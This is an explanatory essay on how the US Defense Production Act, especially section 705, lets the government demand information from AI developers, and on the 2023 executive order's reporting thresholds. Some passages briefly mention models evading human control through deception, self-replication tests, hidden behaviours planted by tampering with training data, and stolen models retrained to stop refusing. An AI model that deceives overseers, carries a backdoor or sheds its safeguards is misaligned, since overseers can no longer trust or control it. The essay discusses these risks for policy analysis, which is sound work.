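# The Defense Production Act and AI developers that refuse government contracts

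## What is contract-based leverage, and what is the Defense Production Act?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (the Act) is a US law that lets the President direct, fund and question private industry for the national defense. Presidents have used it to speed up work on missile defense, ventilators and infant formula. In 2023 President Biden used it to make companies report on their most powerful AI models, and in 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against the AI developer Anthropic. The Act matters to AI policy because Washington usually influences technology companies by buying from them, and a company can decline to sell.

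### Terms for those who sign

Contract-based leverage is the influence the government gains by attaching conditions to work that a company is free to refuse. An agency that wants to buy something sets out what it needs and on what terms. Federal purchasing rules require some standard clauses in nearly every contract. Other terms are specific to the purchase, and the two sides may negotiate them. A supplier that signs the contract accepts all of these terms.

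A president can change the purchasing terms for a whole department at once. In July 2026, President Trump directed the Pentagon to restrict waivers for critical materials from certain countries in defense purchases (Edwards, *Executive Order Seeks to Advance Domestic Critical Material Sourcing, Limit Waivers*, 2026). Manufacturers that sell to the Pentagon now have to watch more closely where their materials come from, while those with no part in defense work don't have to change anything.

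If a supplier breaks a contract term, the agency can withhold payment, or end the contract for default and bill the supplier for the extra cost of buying elsewhere. It can also record the poor performance, which other agencies read before they award their own contracts. The government can bar a supplier from federal work for years for serious misconduct. A supplier that knowingly bills for work that falls short of the terms also risks triple damages under the False Claims Act, an anti-fraud law.

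These penalties affect only firms that have government business or want it. US law does not generally require companies to sell to the government, and a contract binds only those who agree to it. A firm that has already signed can usually decline to renew. The government's leverage therefore depends on how much the firm wants the work. A shipyard whose only customer is the Navy will accept terms that a software company with millions of private customers can refuse.

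Suppose a federal health agency wants a language model to sort insurance claims. Its draft contract requires the developer to share its safety test results, warn the agency before changing the model, and report any security breach within three days. These terms bind the developer only if it signs, and even then they probably cover only the model the agency is buying, not the stronger one still in training. If the developer declines, it can release the stronger model to the public the next day.

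### Information, supply and safe conduct

The government might want any of three things from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It might want information about what the company is training, how it protects the finished model from theft, and what its tests found. It might want supply, meaning use of the model by soldiers, analysts or claims clerks. Or it might want safe conduct, meaning that the company builds and releases its models carefully, whoever the customer is.

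Achieving one of these three aims does not guarantee the others. A developer can report every test result to the federal government and still release a dangerous model. It can also sell the Pentagon a carelessly trained model, and a very careful developer may refuse to sell at all. People who talk about "using the Defense Production Act on AI" often conflate the three aims, but a legal power that serves one may be useless for another.

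An agency can use contract terms to add safety conditions, such as outside testing before it switches a model on, or to demand that a developer drop its own limits on use, such as a rule against certain military applications. The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic concerned limits of that sort. A developer can avoid both kinds of terms by refusing federal contracts, which troubles people who agree on little else. Some want stricter safety rules and object that the developer escapes them. Others want the armed forces to have the best models on the government's own terms and object that a private company can prevent this. Both groups have looked to the Act because it binds companies that haven't agreed to a contract.

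### A law from the Korean War

Congress passed the Act in September 1950, less than three months after war broke out in Korea. Most of the government's World War II powers over industry had lapsed after 1945, and the Truman administration wanted them back. Congress modeled the Act on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, according to *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023), a history from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service.

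The original Act had seven parts, called titles, that let the President requisition property, cap wages and prices, force settlements in some labor disputes and control consumer credit. Congress let four of the seven lapse in 1953, including the one on requisition, so the Act no longer lets the President take a company's property outright. The three surviving titles let the government issue orders to companies, fund them and ask them for information.

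Title I lets the President require companies to accept government orders and fill them before others, and also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used it for a $489.4 million contract with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. Levin's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (2025), testimony to a House subcommittee, includes this case among others. The government still pays for what it orders under Title I. Subject to exceptions in the regulations, however, the company can't refuse the order or serve another customer first.

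Title III lets the President offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to businesses that expand the supply of something the national defense needs. The President can also install government equipment in private factories. The Pentagon has used Title III to expand domestic production of graphite and microelectronics. Before spending, the President must generally find that the item is essential to the national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to provide it in time without help, and that the chosen form of help is the most practical. Spending above $50 million must also involve Congress, although the President can waive most of these requirements in a national emergency or to avert a severe shortfall.

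Title III was rarely used for decades. Levin found no sign of its use between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, and the Pentagon reported only four active projects in 1994. By 2024 it had 56. Funding has grown even faster. Congress put about $952 million into the fund behind Title III in the ten fiscal years to 2019. Since then it has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act as a whole, most of it in one pandemic law, and the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027 alone, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

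A firm can turn down Title III money, even sums this large, just as it can turn down a contract. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed using Title III to bring chip-making machinery to the United States and to guarantee purchases of labeled data for military and intelligence systems. These uses are sensible when sellers are willing. If a developer is unwilling, the government can at most use Title III to fund a competitor, which might eventually solve a supply problem but would not change how the first developer behaves.

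Title VII contains definitions and various other powers. Section 705, the most relevant here, lets the President obtain information from companies by regulation, subpoena or other means. The Commerce Department uses it to survey industries that matter to defense, and Baker mentions a 1994 assessment of the US artificial intelligence sector. Title VII also provides for voluntary agreements, which let competing companies coordinate for the national defense with some protection from antitrust suits. Rival developers could in principle use such an agreement to adopt common safety practices, but any of them could decline to join.

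### What counts as national defense

All the major powers in the Act depend on a link to the national defense, so the definition of that phrase limits how far the law reaches. In 1950 it meant the activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies substantially concerned with defense. Congress has since broadened it several times. It now covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, military and infrastructure aid to foreign countries, and "any directly related activity". It also includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. The most recent amendment, in 2009, added homeland security and infrastructure aid abroad. A bill that the House Financial Services Committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would broaden the definition again, with more emphasis on public health.

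Presidents have made full use of the latitude the Act gives them. After the 2017 hurricanes, the Federal Emergency Management Agency placed 515 priority orders and contracts in about three months, for needs such as housing and electrical repairs. The Biden administration invoked Title I over a shortage of infant formula in 2022. In February 2026, President Trump found in the White House's *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (2026) that glyphosate-based weedkillers met the Title I test for scarce and critical materials. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described the latest payment under the Act, for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

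Critics think this has gone much too far. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned a wartime measure into an all-purpose tool for subsidizing industries they favor. The essay mainly criticizes the subsidies, but the same definition of national defense also governs the Act's compulsory powers. If that definition covers herbicide, it presumably also covers a model that can find flaws in military software.

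Neither AI nor computing appears in the definition, so an AI model has to fall under another heading, such as military production or the protection of critical infrastructure. Baker thought the fit was good enough for the Act to apply to AI, although its drafters had steel and tanks in mind. Baker also pointed out that there has been little litigation and that most of the leading cases date from the 1950s. Presidents have therefore been able to use the Act broadly more because few people took them to court than because judges agreed with them. An AI developer with a great deal to lose might be more willing to challenge an order than a ventilator maker in a pandemic.

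### Who holds the powers

The Act gives its powers to the President, who delegates most of them through *Executive Order 13603* (2012), signed by President Obama. In *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), the law firm Covington likens the order to an operating manual for the Act. The order divides the Title I powers among departments by type of resource. Agriculture gets food, Energy and Interior share energy, Health and Human Services gets health resources, Transportation gets civil transport, and the Pentagon gets only water. The Secretary of Commerce gets everything else.

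AI models and the computers that run them are not on any other department's list, so they fall to Commerce, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the priority system for orders. The Pentagon uses Title I far more than any other agency, more than 300,000 times a year by Baker's count, but for almost everything it buys, it relies on authority that Commerce has delegated to it.

The order also generally lets a department use Title I only for a program that one of four secretaries has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate for the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes that finding for military programs, the Secretary of Energy or the Secretary of the Interior for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for the rest. A Title I order to an AI developer would have to support a program with such a finding.

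These checks last only as long as the President wants them, because he can rewrite the order without Congress's approval. President Trump amended it twice in 2026. The later amendment, *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (White House, 2026), lets the Secretaries of the Interior and Energy each use the energy powers independently. The President can also bypass the order for a single purpose, as Trump did for the weedkillers.

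Congress has a stronger check on the Act because most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them. The stopgap extension printed in the Congressional Record (2026) lasts only until December 11, 2026. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the extension became law in early September.

While the powers last, they match the government's three aims unevenly:

| Part of the Act | Information about models | Supply of a model | Safe conduct |
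|---|---|---|---|
| **Title I:** priority orders and allocation | No general power | Yes, on its face: the President can require a company to accept an order | No express power; the terms of an order or the conditions of an allocation might reach some of it |
| **Title III:** loans, purchases and subsidies | Only what a company agrees to share in return for money | Yes, from companies that take the money | Only as a condition of the money |
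| **Title VII:** definitions, surveys and voluntary agreements | Yes, through section 705 | Only by voluntary agreement | Only by voluntary agreement |

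## What can the Act make a company tell the government?

Section 705 of the Act lets the President demand information from a company even if it has no government contract and doesn't want one. President Obama delegated this power to the Secretary of Commerce in a 2012 executive order, and the Commerce Department exercises it through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

### Who has to answer

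Section 705 lets the government question "any person". The Act defines a person to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, other organized groups, and state and local governments. BIS explained how it applies the definition in a 2015 rule, *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950*. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, still included the rule in July 2026. Charities and universities also count as persons, so an AI developer can't avoid a survey by organizing itself as a nonprofit.

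BIS can survey anyone who makes, supplies, buys, researches or advises on the product under study, even a seller of raw materials several transactions away. A survey about AI models could therefore go to the chip maker, the cloud company that rents out the computers and the contractor that labels the training data. A non-disclosure agreement with a customer or supplier doesn't excuse a company from answering, because the legal duty overrides private agreements.

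BIS may excuse some recipients, including firms that have no physical presence in the United States, have no connection to the subject or are less than a year old. It can also excuse a company if answering would be impractical or take too much time. The exemption for new firms makes sense for a machine shop with no history to report, but a well-funded AI laboratory might train a powerful model in its first year. BIS could still require such a laboratory to answer, because all these exemptions are discretionary.

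### What a demand can include

The President can obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". A regulation can impose the same reporting duty on every company of a certain kind, including companies that don't exist yet. A subpoena is a formal order to a particular company or person. The words "or otherwise" allow less formal demands, such as the letter and questionnaire that BIS normally sends.

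Besides sending written questions, the government can require regular reports and make a company keep records that it would otherwise delete. It can also inspect books, papers, premises and property, and take testimony under oath. An AI developer might have to produce its computing invoices and the logs of a training run, open its data center to inspectors, and send its head of security to testify.

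Section 705 also gives companies a few protections. A company can keep its original records at its own offices if it supplies copies certified under oath, or if it agrees with the government on what the records contain. Anyone under subpoena may bring a lawyer and make their own record of the testimony.

Information demanded under section 705 has to be "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act, though the President has discretion to decide what qualifies. BIS can't use the section to collect evidence for an unrelated tax or consumer protection case. Industry surveys meet the test fairly easily because, as Neenan and Nicastro point out, the government needs to know what domestic firms can produce before it can use the Act's other powers well, especially the subsidies in Title III. In 2003, Congress amended section 705 to explicitly cover studies of how well US industry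 can support the national defense. Lawyers disagree about whether the section also covers permanent reporting on AI safety tests.

Before BIS sends out questions, officials with the proper authority must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and check that no other agency can already provide adequate data. BIS interprets the second condition narrowly, so it may ask a company again for data that another agency holds but BIS can't get. If a developer had shared its test results with one agency under an agreement that kept them from all the others, BIS could probably still demand them.

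### Peacetime use and the expiry date

The President doesn't have to declare an emergency to use section 705. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, concludes that, at most, the information may have to be relevant to the national defense, a term the Act defines very broadly. The Commerce Department has run surveys under section 705 since the mid-1980s, mostly in peacetime.

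When George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the Act in 1992, he objected that collecting industrial data from companies in peacetime would intrude too far into private business. His objection has no legal force, and Congress did not require an emergency when it added industry studies to section 705 in 2003.

It is less clear whether the government could still use section 705 if Congress let the Act expire. The President may use the power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". If the Act lapsed on December 11, 2026, when the extension in the Congressional Record ends, those words would seem to extend the power until December 2028. But section 705 is among the provisions that expire, so a company could argue that the two extra years expire with it. Even if the government won that argument, it might struggle to show that a new survey was necessary to administer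 a law no longer in force. It could more easily justify questions about orders it had issued before the lapse. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress revived it within weeks.

### Who else sees the answers

BIS treats every survey response as confidential, and a company can also request confidential treatment. Either one triggers a ban on publishing or disclosing the information. An official who willfully breaks the ban faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

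The main exception is broad. The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, can release the information after deciding that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of the national defense. Section 705 doesn't give the company a right to object before the release.

Section 705 also does not specify whether BIS "discloses" information when it passes it to another agency. From 1953 to 1992, the section included a paragraph that expressly barred sharing old price-control records with most other agencies. Congress removed that paragraph, and the remaining text has no equivalent. A developer willing to tell Commerce about a weakness in its security might reasonably worry about the answer reaching the Pentagon, particularly if it is in a dispute with the Pentagon.

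A survey response can be confidential without being classified, so it does not automatically get the protections that military secrets do, such as security clearances and secure rooms. If a developer reported that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, officials would have to decide separately whether to classify the details.

These rules make companies more willing to answer candidly, but they keep the answers from the public. Customers, rival developers and outside researchers might never learn of a dangerous test result that BIS had on file.

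### From request to report

An ordinary industrial base assessment begins when another agency asks the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a study. BIS partnered with a Pentagon standardization office on the *Diminishing Manufacturing Sources and Materials Shortages (DMSMS) Cost Metrics Survey*, which asked what it costs military programs when suppliers stop making parts or materials the programs still need.

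BIS and the requesting agency write the survey and choose which organizations will receive it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget then reviews the survey under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which is meant to limit the burden of federal forms, and assigns it a control number. If a survey that needs a number doesn't display a valid one, the government can't penalize anyone for ignoring it.

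Each recipient gets a letter that explains the purpose of the survey, how the government will use the results and how BIS will protect the answers. The questions typically cover products, suppliers, customers, employment, finances and research spending. Under BIS's survey rule, a company that gives only totals when BIS asks for individual figures has failed to comply.

The letter also sets a deadline. BIS can extend it, generally by no more than two weeks at a time. The original deadline applies unless BIS grants an extension. A company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. If BIS finds gaps, it can return the survey with a new due date.

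BIS then combines the answers with other data and writes a report with findings and policy recommendations. It planned to turn the parts survey into a report like a 2010 one it had posted on its website. A published report can describe the state of an industry, but the confidentiality rule protects the individual responses.

This applies whether or not a company sells to the government. In a survey about drug ingredients, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told recipients that section 705 required them to respond and that their individual answers would not affect their eligibility for government funding. The survey therefore covered companies that were not bound by government contracts, and BIS did not use funding as leverage to get answers.

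### What BIS has asked about before

The BIS assessment of the US artificial intelligence sector dates from August 1994, and Bullock and colleagues cite it as the last of its kind before the 2023 executive order. The AI industry was very different then, and its products did not pose comparable risks. The study is still a useful precedent because it shows that the Commerce Department regarded AI as a defense-relevant industry long before large language models existed.

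A 2018 assessment of the supply chain for the C-17, an Air Force transport aircraft, is closer to current concerns about AI. More than ten pages of its report cover what companies were paying for physical security and cybersecurity. Bullock and colleagues use it to answer the objection that a law about production can't support questions about safety. A factory that loses its designs to hackers is a problem for defense production, and so is an AI developer that loses the files containing its trained model. The C-17 assessment is a weaker precedent for questions about what a model can do, because it covered manufacturers' security, not the dangers of their product.

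In February 2022, the government completed a much wider review of the supply chains behind information and communications technology. A review on that scale can show where an industry depends on a few suppliers, but it would be less useful for tracking one developer's next model.

All these studies were one-time efforts, and BIS described its surveys as "one-time exercises" in the 2015 rule. A single survey works reasonably well for an aircraft that stays in service for decades, but an AI developer may release several new models in the time it takes to design a survey, get it approved and analyze the results. Section 705 does not expressly limit the government to single surveys, and its references to reports and record-keeping could support a continuing duty, but BIS had not used it that way until 2023.

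### What happens if a company refuses

If a company ignores a survey, BIS can subpoena the same information. If the company ignores the subpoena too, the government can ask a federal court in any district where the company does business to order it to comply. The Attorney General controls the case. Under Section 706 of the Act, the government can also ask a court directly for an order against anyone who is violating the Act or is about to.

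The company can challenge the demand at the court hearing. Judges generally enforce an agency's subpoena if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the request is specific enough and the information is reasonably relevant. That test, which the Supreme Court set out in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), favors the government. A developer's best argument would probably be that BIS had gone beyond what section 705 allows.

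A company that defies the court's order is in contempt. Judges can impose fines that grow until the company complies, and they can jail individuals. In 2023, a federal court fined Twitter $350,000 for missing a deadline to hand over records under a search warrant. The fine started at $50,000 and doubled each day. At that rate, a company would owe more than $50 million after ten days. The Twitter case did not involve the Act, and another judge might set a lower rate.

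Section 705 also makes it a crime to willfully fail to comply, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum fine was $1,000 until 1992, and a pending House bill would raise it again.

The maximum fine of $10,000 is almost nothing for a frontier developer. A developer with revenue of $17 billion in a 92-day quarter would take in that much in about 4.7 seconds.

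General federal sentencing law probably raises that maximum. An offense that carries up to a year in prison is a Class A misdemeanor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sentencing Classification and Default Federal Criminal Fines by Authorized Prison Term*. The U.S. Code (2011) allows a fine of up to $200,000 against an organization for such an offense if nobody dies as a result. The U.S. Code's *Sentence of fine* lists $100,000 for an individual. These higher limits apply unless the law that creates the offense specifically rules them out, and section 705 does not. The Justice Department (2024) follows this reading for tax crimes in its manual for prosecutors.

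For the developer with $17 billion in quarterly revenue, $200,000 is still about a minute and a half of revenue. If the crime made money or caused a financial loss, a court can raise the fine to as much as twice the gain or loss. A developer that concealed a test result to protect a product launch might have gained millions. Prosecutors would have to show how much of the money came from the concealment, which could be difficult if customers would have bought the product anyway.

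The prison term is a more serious threat than the fine because a company can't serve it on an executive's behalf. A chief executive who personally decides to ignore a lawful demand risks up to a year in prison. But prosecutors would have to prove that the refusal was willful, and they might hesitate to charge someone who had relied on a lawyer's advice that the demand was illegal. Most companies are more likely to be deterred by a court order backed by the threat of contempt.

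### How BIS could check an answer

A false answer is harder to spot than an open refusal because it might look complete, and the survey rule describes no routine audit that would catch it. BIS can return a questionnaire with blank pages, but it would have no obvious reason to return one containing a plausible invented number.

The company official who certifies the answers can face up to five years in prison under a separate federal law, which makes it a felony to knowingly lie to an agency about something that matters to its work. But the certification covers only what the official knows, so the official could honestly sign an incomplete report if a research team never told management about a worrying experiment.

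BIS has the best chance of catching false answers about physical resources. To check how much computing power a developer used for training, it could survey the cloud company and chip supplier and compare their figures with the developer's. It could also look at electricity bills. Claims about security are harder to verify from paperwork, but inspectors could visit the site and question staff under oath.

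If a developer refused to let the inspectors in, the government would probably have to rely on section 706 or get a warrant, because section 705's subpoena enforcement provision mentions only testimony and documents. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant to enter a business without its consent, and the same rule would probably apply to BIS.

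Reports of safety tests would be the hardest to check, because the result of a test depends on how hard the testers tried. A developer could truthfully report that its model failed to help with a cyberattack, after giving the model poor instructions and only a few attempts. It could also run ten tests and report only the three with reassuring results. BIS could expose some of this by demanding the full records and interviewing the testers. It would need experts to test the model to find out whether the developer's tests had missed something.

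Section 705 may not give the government enough access to run its own tests on a company's model. The government can inspect a company's "property", which arguably includes a trained model, but running thousands of experiments on the model goes well beyond inspection in the ordinary sense. The section also does not expressly let the government order a company to run new tests, so a developer that does little testing could have little to report.

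BIS would also need people who can judge the evidence. Bullock and colleagues mention section 703, also in Title VII, which lets agencies hire outside the normal civil service process and pay higher salaries. This would help, although BIS would be competing for staff with the companies it was checking.

### No power to stop a model

Section 705 allows the government to collect information, but it does not authorize officials to approve, delay or forbid the training or release of a model. Even if BIS received a truthful and complete report showing that a release would be dangerous, the government would have to persuade the developer or find authority in another law to prevent it.

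## What did the 2023 executive order require AI developers to report?

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building the most powerful AI models and from owners of very large computing clusters. Developers had to report "on an ongoing basis", whereas the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously run only one-time surveys. Companies had to report whether or not they sold anything to the government.

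The order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole and didn't name section 705. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) concluded that section 4.2 "most likely" relied on Title VII, which contains section 705. BIS confirmed this in September 2024 by citing section 705 as the authority for a proposed reporting rule.

### Which companies the duty covered

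The reporting requirement covered any company developing a potential "dual-use foundation model" or "demonstrating an intent" to develop one. The order defined such a model as one that is trained on broad data, generally uses self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in a wide range of contexts. A self-supervised model learns by predicting missing parts of its data, such as the next word, rather than from examples that people have labeled.

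Finally, the definition requires that the model perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

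A model capable of helping someone make a weapon met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse such requests. This makes sense because users often find ways around refusals, and someone who steals the model can usually train it to stop refusing.

The order did not explain what demonstrates an intent to develop a model. A signed contract for thousands of chips probably would, but a slide in a presentation to investors might not. The definition is also hard to apply to the plans companies had to report, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until someone has trained and tested it. The order therefore set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, which a company can estimate in advance.

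### Training, weights and test results

A developer had to give the government three kinds of information. The first was about its current and planned work to train, develop or produce these models, including how it protected the training process against "sophisticated threats". This protection matters because an intruder who tampers with training data might plant a hidden behavior that appears only after release.

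The second was about model weights, the numbers that are adjusted during training and help determine how a model responds to an input. Anyone who copies the trained weights can run the model without paying to train it. Developers had to report who owned the weights, who possessed them, and what physical and digital measures protected them. The owner and the possessor may differ, for example if a developer keeps its weights on a cloud company's servers.

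Third, developers had to report the results of red-teaming, which the order defined as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Testers act as attackers. They might spend weeks trying to get a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, then record how far they got. Developers also had to describe what they had done to improve those results and strengthen the model's security.

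The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write guidelines for red-teaming within 270 days. Until those existed, companies had to include any red-team results on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
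- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could replicate itself or spread

This list covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so a developer that did little testing had little to report. The results were also not easy to compare. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) reported that companies had committed to a set of categories for the tests but did not yet have to meet a common standard.

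Officials and journalists sometimes described the duty as stricter than it was. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". Shepardson (2024), reporting for Reuters, wrote that developers had to share test results before release. Section 4.2 set no such deadline and, like section 705 itself, gave the Commerce Department no power to hold back a model. Any effect on safe conduct would therefore have been indirect, since a developer might test more carefully if it knew officials would read the results.

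### Owners of computing clusters

The order separately required any person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report it. Such a cluster is a group of linked machines powerful enough to train a frontier model. The report had to disclose that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The requirement applied even to a cloud company that had never trained a model.

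Clusters are useful to track because they are expensive, use a lot of electricity and take months to build. A government that knows where they are can estimate how many companies are able to train a frontier model, even if some of those companies say little about their plans. But the order did not list customers among the things a cluster's owner had to report. If an American developer rented a cluster and did not disclose its training run, the government would not necessarily learn of the run from the owner's report.

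Section 4.2 also covered some cloud customers, but only foreign ones. The order directed the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign person used their services to train a large model that could assist malicious cyber activity. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have to report similar transactions and verify their customers' identities. These rules rested on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President regulate certain transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. A court decision against the use of the Defense Production Act would therefore not by itself have affected them. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the rules in January 2024 as the start of a process, according to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*.

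### The interim thresholds

The order required the Commerce Secretary to define which models and computing clusters had to be reported, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary did so, three interim thresholds applied.

The general reporting threshold for a model was more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations in training. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Integer operations use whole numbers, and floating-point operations use numbers stored in a form of scientific notation.

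Researchers often estimate the number of operations used to train a language model as six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to predict the token and four more to correct the model afterwards. By this estimate, a model with one trillion parameters would cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

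For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Biological models tend to be much smaller than general language models, and a small one might still help someone design a dangerous organism.

The reporting threshold for computing clusters was a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. It applied to machines in a single data center linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. Owners had to report a qualifying cluster even if it stood idle, because the threshold was based on theoretical capacity.

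### How many chips, and how many days

Nvidia quotes several peak speeds for the H100, the leading chip for AI training when Biden signed the order. The speeds depend mainly on how precisely the chip stores each number and whether it uses sparsity, a feature that lets it skip some of the arithmetic when half the numbers in a model are zero. Sparsity doubles the quoted speed, but developers generally don't use it to train large models.

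The number of chips needed to reach the cluster threshold is 10²⁰ divided by the speed of one chip. For the fastest version of the H100, the results are:

| Number format | Peak speed with sparsity (operations per second) | Chips needed | Peak speed without sparsity (operations per second) | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **16-bit** | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | about 50,500 | 0.989 × 10¹⁵ | about 101,000 |
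| **8-bit** | 3.958 × 10¹⁵ | about 25,300 | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ | about 50,500 |

The order didn't specify a number format or whether to count sparsity, so the reporting threshold could be as low as 25,300 H100s or as high as 101,000. An owner of 60,000 H100s would have had to report them under three of the four methods of counting. Developers mostly trained in 16-bit formats at the time, so 101,000 is the most realistic figure.

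A cluster that sustains 10²⁰ operations per second reaches the 10²⁶ model threshold in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of full speed, it would take about 29 days. If the owner's 10²⁰ figure assumed sparsity but the developer trained without it, both times would double, to about 23 and 58 days.

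A developer could also have to report a model trained on a cluster that nobody had to report. For example, 20,000 H100s would be too small a cluster to report, but working in 16-bit at 40% of their peak speed without sparsity, they would reach the model threshold in about 146 days. Used in the same way, 1,000 H100s would reach the lower threshold for biological models in about three days, so a university laboratory or a small drug company could plausibly have had to report a model.

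### The January 2024 survey

The 90-day deadline fell on January 28, 2024. Two days earlier, Raimondo told an audience at Stanford's Hoover Institution that Commerce was using the Act to survey companies. They would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data, according to *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. That sounded broader than the order, which covered only models above the thresholds. A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), described the duty more narrowly, as applying to models trained with a significant amount of computing power.

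BIS later said it issued the survey on January 26, the day of Raimondo's speech. Shepardson reported that the requests would go out "soon", so some companies may have received theirs a little later. Companies would have 30 days to respond. Raimondo told Reuters, "Any company that doesn't want to comply is a red flag for me." Under section 705, a willful refusal could also be a crime.

On January 29, 2024, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that agencies had used the Act to compel developers to report vital information, especially safety test results, and that the companies "now must share" it. Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute, tracked each of the order's requirements. In the final version of its tracker, dated June 2024, it still classed the reporting duty as "in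 progress", partly because Commerce had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

There is some evidence that companies responded. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers. *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), a Commerce Department statement from October, reports that companies had told the department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. These are broadly the subjects listed in the order, though the statement didn't mention the security of model weights.

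The Commerce Department, which was responsible for the survey, made the statement in a press release celebrating the order's first year. It reported no refusals, but it didn't claim that every company had answered, or answered fully.

It is also unclear which models the companies reported on. BIS wrote in September 2024 that the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". If so, companies had to report test results for few or no finished models. The survey may have asked about smaller models, or the results may have come from models still in development. Companies may also have volunteered results to stay on good terms with the department.

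### The quarterly reporting proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the January survey a "pilot survey" in its September 9, 2024 press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which announced a proposal for a permanent reporting system. The text of the proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, and the public had until October 11 to comment.

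Under the proposal, a company would email BIS by January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 each year. It would list any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the following six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have to answer within 30 days. If the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct them. It would have seven days to answer follow-up questions, though it could ask for more time.

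After a company had reported something, it would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, and it could have stopped only after seven such confirmations in a row. BIS would then not have had to guess whether a missing report meant that a company had no plans or had ignored the rule.

A developer that decided in March to begin a large training run in August would have to notify BIS by April 15, and BIS could have detailed answers by early June, two months before training began. If the developer instead decided on April 20 and started on May 1, it wouldn't have to notify BIS until July 15. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at 40% of full speed, could finish the run by May 30, so BIS might learn about the model after the developer had released it.

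BIS's questions would have covered the order's three kinds of information, plus any other information about a model's safety and reliability or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS presented all four categories as requirements of section 4.2, but the fourth does not appear there. The fourth category would have let BIS ask about new dangers without amending the rule, and made it harder for companies to predict what they might have to disclose.

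The proposal also changed several thresholds:

| | Interim threshold in the 2023 order | BIS proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| **General models** | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| **Biological-sequence models** | More than 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
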